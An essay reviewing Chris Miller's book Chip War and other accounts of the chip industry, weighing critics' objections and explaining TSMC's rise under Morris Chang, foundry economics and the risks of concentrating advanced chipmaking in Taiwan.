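# TSMC in Chris Miller's Chip War and other popular accounts of the chip industry

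## The book and its case for telling chip history as a contest between states

*Chip War: The Fight for the World's Most Critical Technology* is a history of the computer chip by the American historian Chris Miller. Scribner published it in October 2022. Miller follows the industry from the first transistor, in 1947, to today's rivalry between the United States and China, and much of the later part is about the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest maker of advanced chips. Miller makes four claims throughout the book: that the history of chips is a contest between states, that the engineer Morris Chang and a new business model made TSMC, that the world's reliance on TSMC is dangerous because China claims Taiwan, and that whoever controls the supply of chips has power over everyone else. The other three claims depend on the first, because it determines which events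 Miller treats as causes.

The book became a New York Times bestseller and won the Financial Times Business Book of the Year award for 2022, the Council on Foreign Relations' Arthur Ross Book Award in 2023, and the 2024 history prize of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Simon & Schuster's *Chris Miller* page lists an updated edition with a new afterword. In November 2026, news came of a documentary adaptation, with Darren Aronofsky producing and Theo Anthony directing.

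Miller teaches international history at Tufts University's Fletcher School and is a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. According to Chris Miller's website, he also advises businesses and asset managers through the consultancy Greenmantle, as well as technology startups, including semiconductor firms. His three earlier books are all about Russia. He first planned to write a history of the early Cold War arms race, according to Tufts University's *Faculty & Staff Media* page. In EconoFact's interview *Are Semiconductors the New Oil* (2022), Miller said his plan changed because he was puzzled that the Soviet Union could build atomic weapons and put the first satellite and the first person into space, yet never mastered computing and fell behind economically and militarily as a result. He therefore started with computing power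 as the cause and the rank of nations as the effect.

### From design to product

A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying transistors, which are switches that an electric current turns on or off. On stands for 1 and off for 0, and with enough switches a machine can carry out any calculation. Earlier computers used vacuum tubes as switches. ENIAC, the US Army's machine of 1946, had 18,000 of them, and one failed about every two days, according to the London Review of Books' review of *Chip War*. In 1958 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments found a way to build several transistors into one piece of material, creating an integrated circuit, or chip. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor independently developed a better version. The main processor in an iPhone 12 has 11.8 billion transistors.

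Making a chip begins with a design, which engineers lay out in specialized software. The design then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin discs of very pure silicon called wafers. The central step is photolithography, which Arthur Goldhammer, in *Chip Shots*, compares in importance to the printing press. The fab coats the wafer with chemicals that react to light and projects the circuit pattern onto it through a mask. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface and deposit new layers of material. Light of a shorter wavelength draws finer features, so more transistors fit on each chip. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that produce it. The chips then go to packaging and testing, often in Southeast Asia, and to assembly into a phone or computer, often in China. In Miller's example of a typical chip, engineers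 in California and Israel design it using a blueprint from Arm, a Japanese-owned company in Britain, and a factory in Taiwan makes it with wafers and gases from Japan.

Few companies now do all of this. A fabless company, such as Nvidia, designs chips and pays another company to make them. A foundry makes chips that others have designed, and a pure foundry, such as TSMC, sells none of its own. Intel traditionally did both the design and the manufacturing. Logic chips process data, memory chips store it, and a more varied third group handles tasks such as sensing, radio signals and power.

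"Leading-edge" chips are those made with the most advanced manufacturing process in production at a given time. The cutoff changes every few years, and any claim about who holds what share of the leading edge depends on where it is set. Roughly two-thirds of chips made today use much older manufacturing technology, brought to market before 2005, according to the editors' questions in *The Endless Chip War* (2026), an interview with the chip researcher Rakesh Kumar.

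### The evidence from four countries

Miller summarizes his organizing claim in the abstract of a talk at MIT, posted on the university's *Chip War* page. He argues that the United States designed and built the most advanced chips, used its control of computing power to stay the leading superpower, and is now losing that edge. He supports this claim with the cases of the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and China, roughly in that order.

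Miller's account of the American chip industry begins with the government as a customer. The first integrated circuits cost fifty times as much as simpler components, and hardly anyone but the government would pay. Fairchild opened three days before the Soviet launch of Sputnik, and within two years orders for the Apollo program had helped raise its annual sales from $500,000 to $21 million. By 1965 the Department of Defense was buying 72 percent of all integrated circuits. Chips then made American bombs more accurate. In Vietnam the average American bomb landed 420 feet from its target, and in 1965 all 638 bombs aimed at the Thanh Hóa Bridge missed. In May 1972, bombs fitted with Texas Instruments chips destroyed it. Miller continues this account to the 1991 Gulf War, after which, he writes, "the Cold War was over; Silicon Valley had won."

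The procurement figures are solid evidence that a government created the first market for chips, but weaker evidence that governments kept directing the contest between states. In *What Do We Learn about Capitalism from Chip War?* (2023), a critique in the socialist magazine Monthly Review, Rahul Varman uses Miller's own account to show that by 1968 the computer industry was buying as many chips as the Pentagon. The United States also lost in Vietnam despite having better bombs, and Varman cites press reports from 1991 that many American bombs in Iraq probably missed their targets.

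Miller's claims about the role of chips in the Cold War vary in strength. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, he argues that leadership in semiconductors was one factor in the American victory, which few would dispute. The line about Silicon Valley goes much further. The Chip Letter's review of *Chip War*, by a writer on chip history who otherwise praises the book's accuracy, questions this stronger claim, arguing that the wider failings of the Soviet economy were probably the bigger cause.

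The Soviet Union is the case Miller knows best. In 1959 the CIA judged it only two to four years behind the United States in semiconductors. Nikita Khrushchev paid for a closed city of chip research at Zelenograd, outside Moscow, and the KGB set up a directorate to steal Western technology. Soviet policy was to copy that technology, but according to Miller this failed because chips kept improving. Gordon Moore of Fairchild had predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year for a decade, and in 1975 he revised the pace to every two years (Moore's law). At either pace, a faithful copy was out of date by the time engineers finished it.

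Kenneth Flamm, an economist who has studied the industry for decades, doubts that the military gap was so clear. In his 2024 review of *Chip War* for the Economic History Association, he points out that the CIA was dismissive of Soviet chips, while the National Security Agency (NSA) was more respectful. In the mid-1980s the NSA found recording devices inside typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow. The devices dated from the mid-1970s and used circuits that were state of the art at the time. They don't show that the Soviets could equip an army with such circuits, but Flamm adds that the CIA itself thought the Soviets had obtained enough foreign equipment to meet their military needs, at very high cost, while civilian industry went short. If that is right, the chip gap weakened the Soviet Union more through its economy than through its arsenal, which is closer to The Chip Letter's view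 than to the story of the smart bomb.

Japan nearly won the contest. The US government let American firms license chip technology to Japan, partly to keep the country in the Western camp, and by the 1980s Japanese companies dominated DRAM, the short-term memory in computers. In 1986 the United States forced limits on Japanese exports, and within a decade Japan's share of the DRAM market fell from 90 percent to 20. Miller attributes the fall to an "unsustainable foundation of government backed overinvestment." Varman objects that the book never mentions the Plaza Accord of 1985, the currency agreement that drove up the yen and made Japanese exports more expensive. That is a gap in a book about power between states, since the accord was an agreement between governments. But the accord can hardly be the whole explanation, because by Varman's own summary Japan still accounted for half of the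 world's investment in chipmaking five years later.

The figure that reviewers quote most often is China's chip import bill, which was $260 billion in 2017, more than Saudi Arabia earned from oil exports or Germany from car exports. China also regularly spends more on imported chips than on imported oil. These comparisons are slightly misleading because, as Miller's own sketch of the supply chain implies, many of the chips go into phones and computers that Chinese factories assemble and export. The bill therefore overstates what China itself consumes, but it does measure how much Chinese factories depend on foreign chips, which is what matters for Miller's argument.

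### The missing economics

Flamm's main complaint is that Miller hardly considers how the economics of chipmaking limited what any government could do. One such limit comes from the learning curve. A chip gets cheaper to make as a firm's total past output rises, because engineers find and remove the causes of defects. The firm that starts first therefore has lower costs, sells more at a lower price, and learns faster still. A latecomer starts with higher costs, even with a perfect copy of the design.

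Miller presents the Soviet decision to copy Western chips as the poor judgment of one powerful official in Moscow. Flamm, an economist, replies that private chip firms tried much the same strategy, letting others pay for the expensive research and then following quickly, and typically did badly too. Miller does mention that Western firms could sell to far larger consumer markets, which is half of Flamm's explanation. But if capitalist copiers failed for the same reason as communist ones, the Soviet failure is weaker evidence about rivalry between states than Miller suggests.

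The other part is scale. Flamm gives figures for what a leading-edge production line cost and how many firms were in the business:

| Year | Cost of a leading-edge line | Producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | about $1 million | 17 (American firms only) |
| 2001 | $2 billion | about three dozen worldwide |
| 2024 | about $15 billion | 3 worldwide |

The count for 1965 covers every American maker of integrated circuits, so it is not strictly comparable with the later ones. The counts from 2001 onward are comparable with each other, and over that period the cost rose more than sevenfold while the number of producers fell from about thirty-six to three (TSMC, Samsung and Intel). A company can recover $15 billion only by selling an enormous number of chips, and the market has room for very few companies that large. Flamm says this concentration "goes unnoticed" in the book. That is a little harsh,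 because Miller writes at length about how few suppliers remain, though he does not give the economic reason for it.

The Chip Letter uses the smartphone to make a similar point. Intel once made the essential part of a mass-market product, the personal computer, and the sales paid for the next generation of factories. When phones became the bigger market, the money and volume went to the firms that made phone chips, and American manufacturing lost that source of funding. Advanced manufacturing could become concentrated in a few companies without any government planning it. The reviewer suggests that the challenge Miller describes may be one of "geopolitics versus economics."

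Some of what Flamm finds missing from *Chip War* would have supported Miller's case. In the late 1980s the US government, citing national security, began to subsidize SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers. Miller's account of it ends with the death of its first chief executive, Noyce, in 1990, but SEMATECH went on for about two more decades and took part in an industry-wide effort that cut the interval between generations of manufacturing equipment from three years to two. After 1994 chip prices fell at record rates and the American share of the world market overtook Japan's. The US government had set out to win a technological contest and apparently did. Miller instead credits the recovery to Micron, an Idaho memory-chip maker. Flamm finds this implausible because most of the growth in American sales in the 1990s came from chips other than memory.

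Flamm also objects that Miller treats Moore's law as a steady background force. Miniaturization sped up in the mid-1990s and later slowed, and recent studies find that quality-adjusted chip prices are no longer falling quickly. The economic advantage of having the newest chips now depends more on what they are used for. Military demand may be different, but a theory that ties a country's rank to leading-edge chips has to account for this change.

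### How much of it is war

Goldhammer, a writer and translator, finds "war" a hyperbolic word for the rivalry of firms like Samsung and Micron, though he grants that it sounds different once China is involved. He reads Miller's material as a story of cooperation. The laser in ASML's extreme ultraviolet machine has 457,329 parts, and ASML makes only about 15 percent of the machine's components itself, getting the rest through several thousand business relationships. No country could have built the machine alone. This is a fair reading of the facts, but it does not refute Miller's, because a specialist that the others cannot replace can also cut them off, a position the book calls a choke point.

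Varman's objection is more political. He thinks Miller treats war as so normal that the reader forgets it kills people, and he reads the book as unintentional evidence of monopoly and cheap labor. Much in the book supports him. Fairchild opened its first Asian assembly plant in Hong Kong in 1963 because labor there cost 25 cents an hour, a tenth of the American rate, and there were no union problems. Miller adds that the map of such plants came to look much like the map of American bases in Asia, and that governments in the region wanted the factories partly to keep the United States interested in defending them. Both labor costs and security influenced where the plants were built, and a history told as a contest between states will tend to emphasize security.

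Kumar has spent more than two decades in and around the industry and published a rival popular history, *The Chip Age*, in 2026. He agrees that states compete over chips but denies that this is new. He told War on the Rocks in October 2026 that states have scrambled for the best chips since chips existed, for missiles in the 1960s, fighter aircraft in the 1970s, computers in the 1980s and satellite navigation in the 1990s. Shortages also recur, as in 2000, in 2011 after the Japanese earthquake, and during the pandemic. He thinks today's stakes are different but "not necessarily higher."

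On the age of the conflict Kumar and Miller hardly differ. Kumar cites *Chip War* for the early scramble, and again for the claim that American denial of chip technology cost the Soviet Union the Cold War. The second citation is odd, because Flamm reports that Miller thinks people overstate how much Western export controls slowed the Soviets. (Flamm's own complaint is that Miller then calls such controls devastatingly powerful against China, without explaining what changed.)

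Kumar is less convincing on the stakes. In *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (2026), a book excerpt that Fortune published two months earlier, he described war games about TSMC's factories and placed chips at the center of "what may be the most consequential geopolitical conflict of our time." Flamm's figures support this view of the stakes. In 2001, a customer who lost one leading-edge supplier had dozens of others in the business; now there are two.

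The best defense of Miller comes from Flamm, who opens by crediting *Chip War* as the first book-length history to focus on the national security case for government support of the chip industry, and the first to detail how Soviet and Chinese policy responded. A book with that focus may fairly leave out a good deal. This answers the complaints that Europe, South Korea, IBM and software get too little room, and most of the complaint about tone, since The Chip Letter is surely right that Miller writes openly from the standpoint of an American policymaker. It does not excuse his treatment of the learning curve or the cost of a fab. Those are rival explanations of the outcomes Miller attributes to national strategy, and a reader needs them to judge whether a government could have changed the result. Flamm applies the same test to Taiwan, pointing out that the United States paid for much of the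 early software that made it possible to separate design from manufacturing, and that Miller never asks why the first pure foundry opened in Taiwan instead of the United States.

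## How the book and its rivals explain TSMC's rise

Miller explains why the first pure foundry opened in Taiwan largely through the life of Morris Chang. According to AmCham Taiwan's *All Eyes on the Global Semiconductor Industry* (2023), a review of the book, he keeps returning to Chang's extraordinary influence. Other writers give more of the credit to the Taiwanese state or to a generation of engineers, and Chang himself gives much of it to a rule about costs. Most of these explanations can be true together, but they differ on what would have happened without Chang.

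### The story in *Chip War*

Chang left China for Harvard in the late 1940s, planning to study English literature. After a year of Shakespeare, he began to worry about earning a living. He recalls in *Chip War* that technical work was the only serious middle-class profession open to a Chinese American in the early 1950s. He moved to MIT to study mechanical engineering, then took a job at Sylvania, an electronics company. He adjusted the production line by day and studied the standard semiconductor textbook at night. In 1958 he joined Texas Instruments (TI). He rose to run its worldwide semiconductor business, and under him TI became the leading producer of integrated circuits, according to the Computer History Museum's *Morris Chang* page. TI passed him over for the top job, and he left in 1983.

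Taiwan's government had wanted Chang for years. K. T. Li, a former economics minister, had persuaded TI to open a chip assembly plant on the island in the 1960s. Hossain's *Taiwan's rise in semiconductors and birth of TSMC* retells the book's key scene, in which Li invited Chang to his office in 1985, told him that Taiwan wanted its own semiconductor industry, and asked how much money it would take.

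TSMC opened in 1987. The government put up 48 percent of the starting capital on condition that Chang find a foreign chip company to supply the technology. The Dutch firm Philips agreed to do so and took 27.5 percent. The rest came from wealthy Taiwanese whom the government "asked" (the scare quotes are Miller's) to invest. One businessman turned Chang down after three meetings. The prime minister telephoned the businessman to remind him how well the government had treated him for twenty years, and he sent a check soon afterward.

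Chang promised that TSMC would never design its own chips. Before TSMC, according to the Chip History Center's *Morris Chang is the father of the semiconductor foundry industry*, chipmakers offered foundry work only to fill spare capacity, and they competed with their foundry customers. A small design firm had to show its plans to a rival and hope the rival would not put its order last. Miller describes the same difficulty at Samsung, which sells its own phones. Other phone companies feared that ideas they shared with Samsung's foundry would turn up in its products. TSMC's promise made it much safer to start a chip company without a fab. More people did so, and their orders went to TSMC.

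Chang's autobiography, whose second volume came out in Taiwan in November 2024, gives a slightly different order of events. TSMC's first customers were Taiwanese. Then Intel and other large chipmakers began outsourcing production of their older chips to TSMC to free their own fabs for newer ones. By 2000, fabless companies such as Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia accounted for 60 percent of its revenue. The fabless boom therefore explains TSMC's later growth better than its survival in the first years.

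### What pooled orders do to the price of a chip

Most of a fab's costs stay the same however many chips it makes. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2023), Miller put the price of an advanced fab at around $20 billion and said the machines account for about 70 percent of its cost over its lifetime. The fab stays at the cutting edge for only a couple of years, so its owner has to recover the money quickly.

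This example uses invented numbers. A fab costs $1 billion a year to own and staff, however many wafers it makes. Materials add $1,000 per wafer. Each customer wants 50,000 wafers a year, and each wafer has room for 500 chips. Yield is the share of those chips that work.

| Invented figures | One customer | Ten customers |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per year | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Fixed cost per wafer | $20,000 | $2,000 |
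| Materials per wafer | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total cost per wafer | $21,000 | $3,000 |
| Yield | 60% | 80% |
| Working chips per wafer | 300 | 400 |
| Cost per working chip | $70 | $7.50 |

Most of the saving comes from sharing the fixed cost. If yield stayed at 60 percent, the ten customers would pay only $10 per chip. The higher yield lowers that to $7.50.

Yield improves with volume because engineers find rare faults sooner when they have more wafers to examine. Customers' designs differ, but the manufacturing process is largely the same, so a fix found on one customer's wafers helps the others too. A company with a tenth of the orders could build a smaller fab, but it would still pay about as much to develop the process.

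Flamm finds the learning curve missing from *Chip War*, and the omission matters more for TSMC than for the Soviet Union. In TVBS News' *Morris Chang on his legacy, TSMC journey and semiconductors*, an interview about his autobiography, Chang called the learning curve his most significant general management strategy and said he had learned it from the consultant Bill Bain. He had already used it at TI, where, according to Stanford Engineering's *Morris Chang* page, he set prices aggressively low and gave up early profits to win market share. Chang thinks that even Intel's former directors, who have argued in print over whether to split off its fabs, do not fully understand the idea. Miller makes Chang a hero of the industry but says little about what Chang considers his main strategy.

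Flamm also objects to Miller's claim that Intel declined because it failed to embrace the foundry model. Flamm asks whether that model is now the only one that can pay for leading-edge manufacturing, and if so, why. Part of the answer, based on the arithmetic above, is that a company can fill a fab with its own products if it sells enough of them, as Intel long did, but fewer companies can sell enough as fabs get more expensive.

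### Why no American company did it first

Chang had already answered much of Flamm's question about the United States in a public dialogue with Miller on March 16, 2023, at a Taipei forum organized by the Taiwanese magazine CommonWealth. More than 300 people attended, at least a third of them senior figures in the industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Founder Supports US Chip Sanctions on China*.

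Chang said there, according to Abachy's near-transcript, that he had presented the foundry idea at a TI planning conference in 1976. He argued that chips would end up in washing machines and cars as well as computers, that TI could not design them all, and that the companies that wanted them might not want to run fabs. He now thinks the idea was premature. A fab then cost perhaps $20 million, so fewer companies needed to share one. Design was also slow (the engineer Federico Faggin had needed almost a year to design the first microprocessor) and hard to separate from manufacturing. In Chang's view, Carver Mead and Lynn Conway supplied what was missing around 1980, when they worked out rules that let engineers lay out a chip without knowing much about the fab that would make it.

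By the mid-1980s the conditions for TSMC's rise were in place, and most of them were American. A researcher who visited Chang with a group in 1996 recalled in the Taipei Times (2017) that Chang told them he had noticed many American design companies with no factories. Somebody in the United States could have built a fab for them, but the established chipmakers had their own products to protect. When Chang looked for a foreign partner, he approached Intel and TI without success. He told TVBS News that if he had been running TI, there would still be a company like TSMC, but it would be called "TexaSemi."

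Six months after his book came out, Miller told the Carnegie Council why new investors preferred chip design to manufacturing. He said the two are roughly equally profitable, but a design company needs a few engineers and some software, while a manufacturer needs billions of dollars up front. An American investor in the 1980s would have picked design nearly every time. If that is right, the pure foundry needed an owner who wanted something besides the best return on capital, such as a government that wanted a chip industry. This explanation answers Flamm better than anything he reports finding in the book, and it gives the Taiwanese state a larger role than the story of Chang's vision does.

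### How much the state did

Chang thinks Miller probably exaggerated the government's role in forming TSMC. He opened the dialogue by warmly praising *Chip War*, telling the audience, "I wish I had written it." He said Miller had a historian's impartiality, whereas he himself had been "a combatant in the war." But he described the government as just an investor, and "not a very willing investor." He said it would have put in nothing without K. T. Li and was eager to sell its shares after TSMC went public in 1994. He acknowledged that the government had also helped by supplying TSMC's original team.

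Flamm complains of nearly the opposite, that Miller writes that Chang remade an industry "with vision and with government support" but gives few details of the forms that support took over TSMC's 37 years. Reviewers have drawn different conclusions from the same pages. The Australian Institute of International Affairs concluded that industrial policy was key to Taiwan's success, while strategy+business' *A new look at the microchip's midlife crisis* credits political and business foresight equally.

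Flamm has the better case on the evidence, because the team that Chang mentions in passing came out of more than a decade of public work. In 1973 the government merged three research laboratories into the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). The following year seven men met in a Taipei breakfast shop and drew up a plan for a chip industry, according to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan’s Chip Dominance*. ITRI licensed a manufacturing process from the American company RCA, sent engineers to the United States to learn it, and built a fab. In 1980 it spun that fab off as United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), Taiwan's first semiconductor company, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan became top chip manufacturer with US help. Can it stay there?*. This all happened before Chang moved to Taiwan. TSMC then started on a production line inside an ITRI building.

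The prime minister's telephone call also suggests that the government was more than a passive shareholder. Chang may well be right that many officials were reluctant, and he has consistently named Li as the exception. When he accepted an award in Li's memory in November 2023, he said, "Without Li, TSMC will not be possible," as the Taipei Times (2023) reported. But this reduces the state's contribution to the foresight of another remarkable man and leaves out the institute that trained the engineers.

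Lin Hong-wen, a Taiwanese journalist who has covered the industry since 1993, credits the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) for its part in TSMC's rise. His book on TSMC appeared in Taiwan in July 2023 and in English in 2025 as *Chip Champion*. In ChinaTalk's *How Taiwan Sees the Chip War*, Lin said he wrote it because *Chip War* and similar books lacked a view from inside the industry, especially in Taiwan. He described 40 to 50 people bringing RCA's technology home, an ITRI line built for mass production rather than laboratory samples, and a science park at Hsinchu where companies could deal with the government through a single office. In his view, the officials had no grand plan and didn't understand semiconductors very well, but they trusted experts who came back from abroad and improved things step by step.

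Lin exaggerated when he said that other books had not mentioned Taiwan's development, since Miller covers TSMC's founding in some detail. But Lin's explanation is broader than Miller's, crediting government support, Chang's leadership and the employees. Elizabeth Sun, a former TSMC deputy spokeswoman, said at the launch of the English edition that this was accurate, according to the Taipei Times. The documentary *A Chip Odyssey* (2025) extends the credit further, to three generations of Taiwanese.

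Flamm's third objection is a good test of all these accounts. In the 1990s Taiwan also tried to build a memory chip industry, and as late as the early 2000s its memory sales roughly equaled its foundry sales. The memory effort failed, and *Chip War* does not mention it. Taiwan's memory makers could draw on the same government, universities and willingness to work long hours as TSMC, so these factors alone cannot explain TSMC's success, though they may have been necessary for it.

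The learning curve may explain the difference. In a chapter called "The Temptation of DRAM," Chang recalls that before he founded TSMC, Lee Kun-hee of Samsung invited him to South Korea, showed him the company's investments in memory, and suggested that the Taiwanese work with Samsung instead of investing themselves. Chang thought Samsung's experience in memory had put it ahead of anything Taiwan could do. Taiwan was a latecomer to memory and faced a leader with lower costs, whereas a pure foundry had no established leader to catch. The case that Miller leaves out would therefore have strengthened his argument for Chang's business model.

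### Engineers and customers

The business model alone does not explain why TSMC now makes the most advanced chips. According to Lin, it started three to four generations behind the best in the world. It first showed signs of leadership around 2000, with its 130-nanometer process (manufacturers name generations in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer ones). In 2009 Chang returned as chief executive and invested heavily in the 28-nanometer generation, and TSMC slowly overtook its rivals. That decision is probably the strongest evidence for Chang's personal importance after the founding. By the second quarter of 2025 TSMC held 70.2 percent of the world foundry market, according to Caixin Global's *How Morris Chang Built TSMC Into a Chipmaking Colossus* (2026). All other foundries shared the rest, including UMC, which came out of the same institute seven years before TSMC.

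Chang gives much of the credit to the people in the fabs. When a machine breaks down at one in the morning, he told Miller, workers in the United States fix it by nine and workers in Taiwan fix it by two. He recalled that TI found in 1981 that its new fab in Japan was getting twice the yield of its old one in Houston, and he said that equipment ran at least 90 percent of the time in Japan, against 60 percent in the United States. A fab that runs 60 percent of the time has 50 percent more fixed cost per wafer than one that runs 90 percent of the time.

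But Chang's figures come from Japan, and he said South Korea had the same advantage. Work culture may help explain why manufacturing moved to East Asia, but it does less to explain why TSMC beat Samsung. Boston Review's *Semiconductor Island* similarly argues that neither hard work nor the focus on manufacturing explains why this happened in Taiwan, and looks for the answer in centuries of colonization. But a cause that old would apply equally to Taiwan's memory makers.

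Lin thinks customer service matters even more than technology. TSMC has over 30 important customers who often change their plans, and it rearranges production to suit them. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, arrives at 4:30 in the morning to speak to customers in Europe and America. Lin also says that TSMC could not keep its profits without its technical lead, so his ranking of service above technology is hard to take literally. He is more convincing on Intel and Samsung, which must choose between their customers' products and their own whenever they have a better process.

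Stephen Witt's *The Thinking Machine* (2025) approaches the industry from the customer's side. It is a biography of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips are behind the AI boom, and it won the same Financial Times award as *Chip War*, three years later. Like Miller, Witt tells the story of a founder who saw something early. *Betting on AI* (2026), a Hoover Institution interview about the book, focuses on why Huang bet so heavily on AI when no one else did. A foundry doesn't decide which chips the world will want, and its fabs fill up when its customers guess right, so Witt's story explains part of TSMC's rise that Miller's chapters on Chang cannot.

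Chang valued Huang enough to consider him for chief executive of TSMC in 2013, Chen reports in *TSMC founder Morris Chang offers personal insights on Intel's leadership dilemma*. Huang declined, and Chang said the appointment would have been difficult anyway, because Huang owned 7.5 percent of Nvidia and the head of TSMC must not hold shares in an important customer.

### How far the founder explains it

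Chang's career is the best reason to doubt a story that credits TSMC's rise to one man. He resigned three times in five years, from TI, from the electronics company General Instrument, and from ITRI, and he told TVBS News that by then TSMC was his only remaining option. He had the foundry idea in 1976 at TI, then the largest semiconductor company in the world, but nothing came of it. By 1985 fabs had become expensive, design had separated from manufacturing, and American engineers were starting companies without fabs. Taiwan had a trained team and a government willing, however grudgingly, to pay for almost half the venture.

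But those conditions could easily have led to a different company. When Chang took over ITRI, the first item on his predecessor's list of unfinished business was that three chip companies each wanted the institute to build them a fab. The three fabs together would have cost more than $100 million. ITRI could have refused, built a fab for only one of them, or built three fabs that were each too small to make chips cheaply. Chang proposed a company that would run one fab for all three and any other customer, and would sell no chips of its own.

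## From TSMC's dominance to the danger over Taiwan

Pooling orders made TSMC's chips cheap but also put most of the world's advanced chipmaking on Taiwan, which China claims and which lies about 110 miles off its coast. Miller thinks this endangers everyone who buys electronics. He summarizes the argument in *The War Over the World's Most Critical Technology*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview about the book. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced processors. Replacing its fabs would take years, because the machines inside them are scarce and themselves contain chips. If a war or blockade cut off the supply, the world's manufacturers would lose several trillion dollars, and Miller expects it would be the worst disruption to manufacturing since the Great Depression.

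A severe earthquake could stop the fabs too, and the first two steps of the argument don't depend on China. Fabs in other countries protect buyers against both an earthquake and a war, while a stronger navy helps only against a war.

### Where the 90 percent comes from

In UnHerd's *How America can win the Chip Wars* (2023), Miller said that Taiwan produces around 90 percent of advanced processors and over a third of the new computing power the world adds each year. The second figure is the better guide to how much computing the world would lose if Taiwan's production stopped, because it covers the calculating capacity of all new chips, including those from older fabs in many countries, while the first covers only the most advanced processors.

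The 90 percent figure comes from an April 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's lobby. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that argues for a restrained foreign policy, cites the report but puts Taiwan's share at 92 percent. The data cover manufacturing capacity in 2019 for processes below 10 nanometers. South Korea had the other 8 percent. Miller's figures for older processors match the report, so he probably took the 90 percent from it too.

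The cutoff somewhat overstates Taiwan's dominance. In 2019 Intel was starting to sell 10-nanometer chips that packed in transistors about as densely as TSMC's 7-nanometer ones, but a cutoff just below 10 nanometers excludes them. According to Defense Priorities, advanced processors made up only 2 percent of the chip market, so Taiwan's near-monopoly covered less than 2 percent of all chips. But Miller estimates that if Taiwan's chips disappeared, smartphone production would fall by far more than half, and data centers would lose their source of almost all the processors that run AI.

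Later accounts give much the same share. Lin, the Taiwanese journalist, told ChinaTalk in 2024 that TSMC makes over 90 percent of the world's advanced processors. TSMC's 70.2 percent share in mid-2025 was of the whole foundry market, including older generations of chips, so the two figures are not comparable.

### What a stoppage would cost

The 2021 report also contains a cost estimate, which Defense Priorities quotes. If Taiwan's foundries stopped for a year, they would lose $42 billion in revenue, and makers of electronic devices would lose $490 billion. If the stoppage were permanent, building enough capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion.

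Three years at $490 billion a year comes to about $1.5 trillion. Miller's "several trillion" is higher, and he doesn't explain in the interview how he arrives at it. But the lower figure counts only electronics makers' sales and predates the AI boom. On the other hand, lost sales overstate the damage, since a company that can't make phones doesn't buy screens for them, and many customers would keep their old phones longer. A loss in the trillions is plausible for a stoppage lasting several years, but it is hard to be more precise.

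A war over Taiwan could also disrupt the supply of less advanced chips. Miller says Taiwan has 31 percent of the capacity for the older processors common in cars and household goods, and China has another 23 percent. A war could cut off more than half of the supply. The effect on production of these goods could be even larger, because one chip often can't replace another. During the shortage of 2020 and 2021, thousands of almost finished cars sat idle while carmakers waited for the last chip.

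The claim that replacement would take years has good support. TSMC chose Phoenix, Arizona, for a fab in 2020, and TSMC (2022) scheduled production to start there in 2024, so one fab was expected to take four years in peacetime with a willing host government. Miller's point about the chips inside chipmaking machines is weaker. Toolmakers did report delays during the shortage, but they need few chips compared with phone makers, and governments could give them priority in an emergency. Speeding up production of the machines or finding people who can run them would be much harder.

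Some of the larger estimates of economic losses cover a whole blockade or conflict, not just a chip shortage. A US government analysis put the cost of a Chinese blockade at up to $2.5 trillion, and Bloomberg put it at about $5 trillion. Defense Priorities cites an internal Chinese report estimating that the world economy could lose over $2.6 trillion if the United States stayed out of the fighting but imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Sanctions on that scale would be very costly even if Taiwan made no chips.

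### The silicon shield

Some people in Taiwan find these numbers reassuring. They hope the chip industry will act as a "silicon shield", either because China will hold back to keep its own factories supplied with Taiwanese chips or because the United States will step in to keep American companies supplied.

The term "silicon shield" is older than TSMC's lead. In September 2000 the International Herald Tribune ran an article by the journalist Craig Addison headlined "A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China." Lin also traces the term to foreign media. He says that ordinary Taiwanese may not use it but widely share the sentiment, and that most agree TSMC is a "nation-guarding sacred mountain." President Tsai Ing-wen later adopted the term "silicon shield."

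Miller doubts that the "silicon shield" will protect Taiwan, though retellings of *Chip War* often present him as a believer in it. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he hoped Tsai was right but was "not sure that she is," and that her steps to strengthen Taiwan's defenses were the smarter policy. He cites Germany, which bet that energy trade would make Russia more peaceful. Russia went to war anyway and ruined the future of its gas industry. He told UnHerd that there is little historical support for relying on "mutual-assured economic destruction" to keep the peace.

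The German case is not a close match. Russia was selling the gas and attacked a third country, so it could hope that Germany would keep buying, whereas China would be attacking its own chip supplier. That should make the shield stronger than the gas trade was. But the German case does show that a ruler may accept a large economic loss for territory, or misjudge how large the loss will be, which is enough for Miller's argument. Miller also allows that Xi Jinping may not reason as Vladimir Putin does.

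Miller is equally doubtful that China would attack Taiwan for its chips. He told UnHerd that Chinese leaders know Taiwan makes a lot of chips, but that the Communist Party wanted the island long before it made them and talks about it in terms of national rejuvenation.

Defense Priorities explains why seizing the fabs would probably fail. A sudden shutdown damages the machines, and TSMC's engineers might refuse to work for an occupier. The fabs also need a constant supply of parts and materials from the United States and its allies, who could cut it off even if China held the fabs. Even so, a prominent Chinese economist said in 2022 that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia.

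*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) suggests that a Dutch lithography machine, rather than aircraft carriers or nuclear arsenals, may deter the next war over Taiwan. The threat of losing ASML's machines makes the fabs a poor reason to invade, but it does less to counter China's other reasons for wanting the island.

### Whether chips are a reason to fight

In the autumn of 2022, around the time *Chip War* came out, Defense Priorities argued that the shield fails whichever way China weighs the losses. If losing Taiwan's chips is enough to hold China back, China will wait until it can make its own. If China is willing to accept the much greater losses of fighting the United States, losing the chips won't deter it.

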